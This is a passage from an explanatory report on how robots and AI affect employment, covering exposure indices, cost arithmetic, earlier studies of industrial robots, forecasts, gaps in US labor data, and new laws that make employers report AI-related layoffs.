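| Waymo | About 4,000 driverless vehicles in October 2026 | 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 |
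| Tesla | Early production on a new humanoid line by October 2026 | Line designed for a million humanoids a year |
| Aitu | Prototype at 20 to 30% of human speed in June 2026 | Regular factory work by the end of 2026 |

Waymo's target is the most believable, because the company would be making more of something that already works. Tesla's is less believable. At full capacity, its line would match the whole world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies sales of fewer than about 8,200 robots that year. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also wrongly predicted in 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

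### What a robot's work costs

A robot's price can be misleading if it works slowly. The cost to compare with a worker's hourly pay is:

cost of one hour's worth of human work = robot's cost per hour ÷ robot's speed relative to a person

Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and works 12,000 hours before it wears out, which comes to $5 an hour. Repairs, electricity and supervision add another $5 an hour. If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, it takes four hours to do what a person does in one, so that work costs $40. A worker who costs $25 an hour is much cheaper. Halving the robot's purchase price would only reduce the $40 to $30, while doubling its speed would reduce it to $20.

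The cheapest humanoids already cost less than this. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot. But buyers also need the robot to do the work around the main task. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean report on Anthropic's study, gives the example of welding. Robots with cameras can weld, but automating the rest of the job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person. Packing is one of the jobs where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of its tasks.

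Robots also save employers more money where wages are high, so exposure depends on the country. *Global Automation Atlas* therefore rates 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries.

### Rating jobs for exposure to robots and AI together

Anthropic's index measures whether robots that exist today can do each physical task. It defines robots as autonomous machines that sense and act, including driverless cars as well as humanoids. As 최 explains, it also distinguishes tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, from those they can do in tidy workplaces such as warehouses or in unpredictable ones such as roads.

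Physical tasks take up 46% of working time in the United States. Robots can do 74% of them under at least some conditions, which is 34% of all working time. Adding the tasks language models can do brings the total to about 80%. If there is little overlap between what robots and language models can do, about 12 of the remaining 20 percentage points are physical work that today's robots can't do, and the rest is mainly work with other people.

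A task counts toward the 80% even if a robot can do it only in a specially designed factory and most people who do it work elsewhere. The 0.3% figure is a better guide to which jobs employers could profitably automate now, though it doesn't allow for robots becoming cheaper or faster.

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, ask instead which occupations would be most exposed if robots became much more capable. They had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, relate to 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. They then weighted the abilities by how much each occupation needs them:

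robot exposure = sum of (importance × level needed × relatedness to robots) ÷ sum of (importance × level needed)

The scores below are in standard deviations from the average occupation.

| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
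| Architecture and engineering | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

Across 22 job families, the two rankings are almost exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A programmer trying to get away from AI would therefore tend to move toward the jobs that better robots would affect most. Healthcare practitioners are close to average on both measures, as expected for a mixed job.

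These scores measure how closely a job relates to robot capabilities, not whether a robot could do the job. Airline pilots rank 14th of 774 occupations, although US airlines must have two pilots in the cockpit. Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound and advise using it only to rank occupations.

The two studies disagree about repair work. Sartor and colleagues rank it among the most exposed job families, whereas Anthropic finds that today's robots can do little of it, even in highly controlled environments. Both can be right, because repair draws on abilities that robot makers are trying to reproduce but haven't yet. Better robots would make the biggest difference in this kind of work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which is based on *Moravec's paradox*, also ranks maintenance and construction among the least exposed categories. The paradox is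 the observation that reasoning is easy for computers, while the movements of a small child are hard.

### What earlier robots did to jobs

Industrial robots have been in factories for decades, so economists can measure what they did to employment. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They couldn't count the robots in each area, so they estimated exposure from its industries:

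area's exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per worker in that industry)

An area with many car workers scores high on the measure because carmakers bought the most robots. The researchers used the rise in robots in European industries so that the measure would reflect advances in technology rather than how well American companies were doing.

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the US population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That amounts to about 400,000 fewer jobs by 2007, or roughly 0.3% of national employment.

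Economists have questioned both the cause and the size of the effect. Car-making areas had other troubles in these years, and Acemoglu and Restrepo may have missed some of them, though they controlled for several, including Chinese imports. Comparing areas shows only how much worse one did than another, so the national figure depends on a model of how areas trade with each other. Mishel and Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argued that the losses were small compared with those from trade with China.

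Robots may destroy jobs mainly at competitors of the companies that adopt them. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found in *Robots and Firms* that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%, while those without robots lost jobs. A study of adopting companies alone would miss those losses.

In Germany, robots seem to have caused no overall job losses, although the country had 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that areas with more robot-intensive industries lost manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014 but gained as many in services. Existing manufacturing workers were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many stayed with the same employer but changed occupation. The whole decline in manufacturing jobs came from companies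 hiring fewer young people entering the labor market.

This closely resembles what has happened to junior developers, but it happened without generative AI. It supports the view that companies adjust to new technology by hiring fewer beginners, and suggests that entry-level jobs can decline for 20 years without leading to mass layoffs.

But Germany may be a special case. Its unions and works councils make layoffs difficult, and it exports many of the cars and machines its robots help make, so higher productivity could win it customers abroad. The study also measured robots by industry, so it can't show whether a worker's employer bought any. Like the American study, it compared areas, so it could miss effects on the whole country. Neither study provides much evidence about robots that can move between tasks, because nearly all the machines they cover stayed in one place and repeated one movement.

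### Forecasts

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the best-known skeptic. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and videos of people working don't capture what their hands feel. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in actual use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He also expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels, because a full-size walking robot is dangerous when it falls. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest too.

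RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, expects the opposite. It predicts that humanoid robots will replace people as quickly and completely as cars replaced horses on the roads, which took about fifteen years. But cars could already do a horse's main job when they spread, whereas the clothing robot works at a quarter of a person's speed.

Forecasters have long been too optimistic about household robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have one by 2020. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't prove that today's methods will fail. Driverless taxis also missed many deadlines before they started carrying passengers.

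Anthropic projects slower progress than company targets or RethinkX suggest. For half a century, the amount of physical work beyond robots' abilities has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that rate, the share of physical work that robots can't do would fall only from 26% to about 21% in ten years. Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, and if that continues, robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks.

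The 40 years depend almost entirely on prices falling 3% a year, which would lower them by about 70% over that period. If mass production made robots 20% cheaper each year instead, the same fall would take less than six years. Most of the past decline comes from machines that companies bought in small numbers and paid engineers to program, so it may be a poor guide to robots that are made by the million and learn from examples. But a cheap robot still has to be able to do the work, and the 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes suggests that robots often can't yet.

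## What data would settle these claims?

No US dataset records every worker's age, occupation and employer each month, and none shows which AI tools each employer uses. This is a large part of why economists still disagree about a fall in junior hiring that began in 2022. The predictions about computer work and robots are hard to test because many of the people who make them give no date. For example, no data could refute the claim that AI will eventually do every computer job. The table covers versions of these claims specific enough to be proven wrong.

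| Claim | Expect if true | Expect if false | Where to look | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools reduce junior hiring | Companies that happen to get coding agents early hire fewer junior coders than similar companies still waiting | Both groups hire alike, or junior hiring recovers while AI use keeps growing | AI suppliers' sales records linked to employment records | Hiring results possible from late 2027, headcount later |
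| AI can take over most computer jobs | Experienced workers lose jobs and pay in many exposed occupations, and companies accept most AI work unchecked | Experienced workers' jobs and pay hold up even where AI does most tasks | Payroll records, the American Community Survey, unemployment claims, audits of AI's work | August 2027 for Suleyman's forecast about tasks, May 2030 for Amodei's about entry-level office jobs |
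| Robots will extend this to physical jobs | Robots work whole shifts without help for less than a person costs, and jobs disappear first where robots arrive first | Robots keep needing help or stay too expensive, or early-adopting places keep their workers | Robot operators' logs, regulators' data, local employment records | About 2028 for driverless taxis, probably the 2030s for general-purpose robots |

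The hiring claim may also be true only of some employers, for example if agents reduce junior hiring at banks but increase it at startups.

### What US data lack

A good test of the hiring claim needs monthly records of every job at every employer, including the worker's age and occupation and the employer's name. If the records leave out startups, for example, they will appear to show a lost job when a beginner joins a startup instead of a bank. Researchers also need to know what AI each employer uses, for example from its licenses or spending. Each existing source has some of this information.

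| Source | How often | Age | Occupation | Employer | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll sample | Monthly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly | Yes | Yes, but too few people | No | No |
| American Community Survey | Yearly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Monthly counts, published quarterly | No | No | Yes | No |
| State wage records | Quarterly | Yes, once linked to other records | In a few states | Yes | No |
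| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Every few months | No | Yes | No | Claude only |

The ADP sample comes closest. The version behind the Canaries Dashboard covers 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes only firms with five years of ADP records, which leaves out new companies. It also moves that five-year window forward each month. If it keeps doing so, from late 2027 the window will no longer include ChatGPT's release, and the lab will need another way to keep its baseline. The lab plans a larger sample, reweighted to represent employers better.

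State wage records cover nearly every payroll job, including those at startups, because employers file them every quarter for unemployment insurance. But most states don't ask for workers' occupations, so *You're (not) Hired* compares industries instead, which groups a software company's receptionists with its developers.

Congress has heard proposals to fix both problems. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July hearing where Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged lawmakers to add occupation to wage records. Alaska and Washington state already require this. Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington, so researchers could learn a good deal about junior developers from that state's records alone.

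Palagashvili also suggested linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and pay. The Census Bureau already holds both kinds of data, so this may be the cheapest improvement. However, a company that reports using AI might have a coding agent on every team or just a few people asking a chatbot for advice. Spending or license records would distinguish these cases, but AI suppliers hold those records and have no general duty to share them.

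### What Nordic registers offer

Norway collects most of the data that the United States lacks. Since 2015, Norwegian employers have reported each employee's pay, hours and occupation every month through a single system shared by the tax, welfare and statistics agencies. Each resident has a personal identification number, which lets researchers link these reports to age and education and follow people from one employer to the next. The data include graduates who join three-person startups as well as those who end up working in shops.

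Denmark has similar records, but they don't show who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard also needed a survey. Repeating the survey now that coding agents have spread would be useful.

The Nordic countries are small. Norway has roughly 3 million employees, about 2% of the American number, so it has few 22-year-old developers, and one large employer's decision can noticeably change the total. Hiring and firing also work differently there than in the United States. Nordic data could show whether AI reduces junior hiring, but not how much it does so in the United States.

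Even with complete records, researchers still wouldn't know what caused a change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider it promising to compare companies that adopt AI with those that don't, but warn that adopters aren't typical. Researchers therefore also need cases where some companies got AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

### Using contract reviews again for coding agents

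Scheduled contract reviews did this for GitHub Copilot, because companies were more likely to buy it when a review came up, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed. Researchers could repeat the method for coding agents, since Raymond and Dillon note that suppliers routinely sell new products, upgrades and bigger usage budgets through existing contracts. They would need a supplier with many corporate customers and a list of review dates set before its agent went on sale. They could then compare hiring at companies that had reached their review with hiring at those still waiting.

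The method fails if reviews don't change which companies have the tool. A review raised Copilot adoption by about 20 percentage points within a year, but an agent may arrive through a company's cloud provider or as an update to software it already pays for, without waiting for a review. If a review raised adoption by only 5 points, researchers would divide the review's effect on hiring by 0.05 instead of 0.20 to estimate the tool's effect. A 2-point error in the review's effect would then become a 40-point error in the tool's effect, instead of a 10-point error.

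It also fails if the review changes something else that affects hiring. Copilot was the only AI product that GitHub's dedicated sales force sold at the time. If a company now buys an agent, an AI security scanner and an automated code reviewer at the same meeting, the estimate will combine the effects of all three.

Companies waiting to buy one supplier's agent today may already be using another's, which would make the estimated effect too small. This was less of a problem during the Copilot study. Companies had few alternatives then, since the versions of Claude Code and Cursor for large companies came out only in August and October 2025. Most companies waiting today would also have code completion already, so the proposed study would measure what agents add to older tools, not the total effect of AI.

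Researchers should use only the first review after an agent goes on sale, as Raymond and Dillon did for Copilot, because a company that likes the product might reschedule the next review. The calculation also assumes that hiring depends on whether a company has the tool, not how long it has had it, which is doubtful for agents because they improve within months and take time to learn.

Results might take years to appear. Copilot's business version came out in January 2023, and the study followed in November 2026. At that pace, a study of an agent that reached large companies in August 2025 would appear in mid-2029. Results by late 2027 are realistic only if a supplier shares its records early.

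### Why headcount takes years to show an effect

Raymond and Dillon's estimated 1.6% fall in technical headcount was too small for their study to detect, because its standard error was 1.8 points. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error:

smallest significant gap = 1.96 × 1.8% ≈ 3.5%

They calculate that if the slowdown in hiring continued, it would produce a gap of about 3.5% after roughly two years. Even then, the test would have only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because an estimate must reach about 3.5% to be significant, and chance would push it below that about as often as above. For an 80% chance, the true gap would have to be about 5%, which would take nearly three years.

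A larger study would help, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of companies. The study had 5,414 companies and would need almost five times as many for a 1.6% fall after one year to be statistically significant.

Waiting longer creates another problem because companies typically have a review every year. Two years after the first reviews, hardly any company would still be waiting for its own. Researchers could avoid this by finding a supplier with three-year contracts.

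Studies that find no change in total headcount within a year or two are weak evidence that AI has no effect on beginners. Counting junior hires should show any change much sooner.

### Signs that AI is replacing whole occupations

If AI were taking over whole computer occupations, experienced workers would start losing jobs too. The ADP data could show this within months, but so far they show employment growing among older developers. A fall in employment among developers aged 35 to 49 would be a serious warning if it lasted a year or more while occupations less exposed to AI kept growing. Because the ADP data and the American Community Survey have given different results for young workers, the fall should also appear in the survey, whose 2026 results are due in autumn 2027.

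Falling pay, including bonuses and shares, would be another sign. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, because hiring fewer low-paid beginners raises average pay even if nobody gets a raise. Steady pay wouldn't prove an occupation safe, as the history of accounting clerks shows.

If AI were replacing workers, employers would also dismiss more people. California has the best data on this, because people who claim unemployment benefits there choose their previous occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched these occupations to AI exposure ratings and found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. Those occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8% in 2017–19 to 30.3% in 2023–25, but the increase was not statistically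 significant.

The data are less reassuring for college graduates. Claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. The end of the pandemic boom probably explains the 2023 peak, but it explains less well why claims were still high three years later. The researchers rightly say they can't attribute this to AI without knowing which employers use it.

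To check whether AI layoffs would show up in their data, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Before the layoffs, these employers' workers filed about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. A mass layoff therefore shows up quickly in the data. The check doesn't confirm that AI was the cause, because the researchers chose the six cases from company statements and press coverage.

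Unemployment claims are of little use for testing the claim about hiring, because few new graduates qualify for benefits. But they are a good early warning of job losses among experienced staff, and California now updates the figures every month. According to the September update of the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), the three-month average of unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations fell 4.4% from the month before, to about 49,900.

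The most direct sign would be companies accepting AI's work without a person checking it, but no statistical agency measures this. The count of reversed code changes in He et al. is one clue, but it misses mistakes that nobody has noticed. Independent experts could check a random sample of the unreviewed work. If they found no serious mistakes in 300 changes, the true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 1%.

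Records of whether people check AI's work would also help separate AI's effects from a recession's. A recession would also reduce experienced workers' employment and pay, but it wouldn't make AI's work reliable enough to accept unchecked.

### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (reported in Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Cuts attributed to AI made up 21% of all the cuts it counted.

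Giella reports that no company cited AI in New York's official layoff notices in the year after the state added a question about automation, though Narayanan and Kapoor found one small exception.

Companies have more reason to blame AI for job cuts when they talk to investors than when they fill in government forms. A chief executive who says AI made jobs unnecessary sounds more capable than one who admits to hiring too many people or losing customers. On a government form, the same explanation brings no benefit and may attract questions from regulators and unions. Neither source is therefore a reliable guide to why companies cut jobs.

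"AI" can also cover several reasons for cutting staff. The company may already have software that does the work, may expect to have it next year, or may need the money for data centers. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the rules make clear what counts.

Even at face value, 142,393 cuts come to about 13,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Announcements also don't capture slower hiring, since a company can hire half as many graduates without announcing it.

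### How to measure robots' progress

A demonstration video doesn't show how often somebody stepped in to help. The most useful figures are how long robots work between interventions and how long each intervention takes. If every robot needs ten minutes of help an hour, one person can look after at most six. If each needs ten minutes per eight-hour shift, the limit is 48.

Companies would have to agree on what counts as an intervention. California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a human driver takes over. The results were hard to compare, partly because companies disagreed about which takeovers they had to report. A warehouse operator could similarly leave out help given by remote control.

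Cost per completed task should include the cost of fixing failures. Suppose a robot costs $10 an hour and attempts to pack 40 parcels in that time, but a worker has to repack four of them at a cost of $2 each. Including the repacking raises the robot's cost per parcel from 25 cents to 45 cents ($18 ÷ 40). A person who costs $25 an hour and packs 80 parcels in that time packs each one for 31 cents.

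To find out whether robots reduce employment, researchers can compare places that get them early with places that get them later. Driverless taxis are the best current case, because Waymo enters one city at a time. Researchers could track the number of drivers and their earnings in its first 13 metropolitan areas and in the cities next on its list. But Waymo chooses cities that suit its business, and their taxi markets may have been changing anyway. Many drivers are also self-employed, so payroll data miss them. Palagashvili asked Congress for a faster measure of self-employment. She wanted to see whether AI encourages it, but the same data would also help track drivers.

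In warehouses, researchers should include competitors that don't buy robots, since that is where the job losses appeared among Spanish manufacturers.

### New reporting laws and bills

Governments are mostly responding by asking employers whether AI caused a layoff. California's SB 951, enacted in September 2026, will require employers to answer that question in notices of mass layoffs from July 2027, and the state will publish the totals every quarter. Giella reports that Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October. Both laws depend on the employer's own explanation, so they are likely to have the same weakness as New York's notices.

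New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Companies would have to report layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and unfilled positions that resulted from AI, according to 林's Taiwanese news report, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (2026). They would file by March 1 each year and could be fined up to $500 a day for not complying. The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

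Asking about unfilled positions is an improvement, since junior jobs have mostly disappeared that way. But managers often won't know whether they would have filled a job without AI. A more useful survey would ask how many junior developers a company hired and how much it spent on coding agents, and leave the question of cause to researchers.

Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI's labor market effects between March 2025 and March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would do more to improve the data by adding questions about AI to federal surveys and tracking how workers move between affected jobs. But it would only encourage companies to share data on their AI use, and those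 that volunteered might not be typical.

A House committee has advanced the AWARE Act, which would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect data on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. A broader draft bill from June, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), would also include AI questions in federal surveys. But the House left Washington early in September and wasn't due back until after the midterm elections, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
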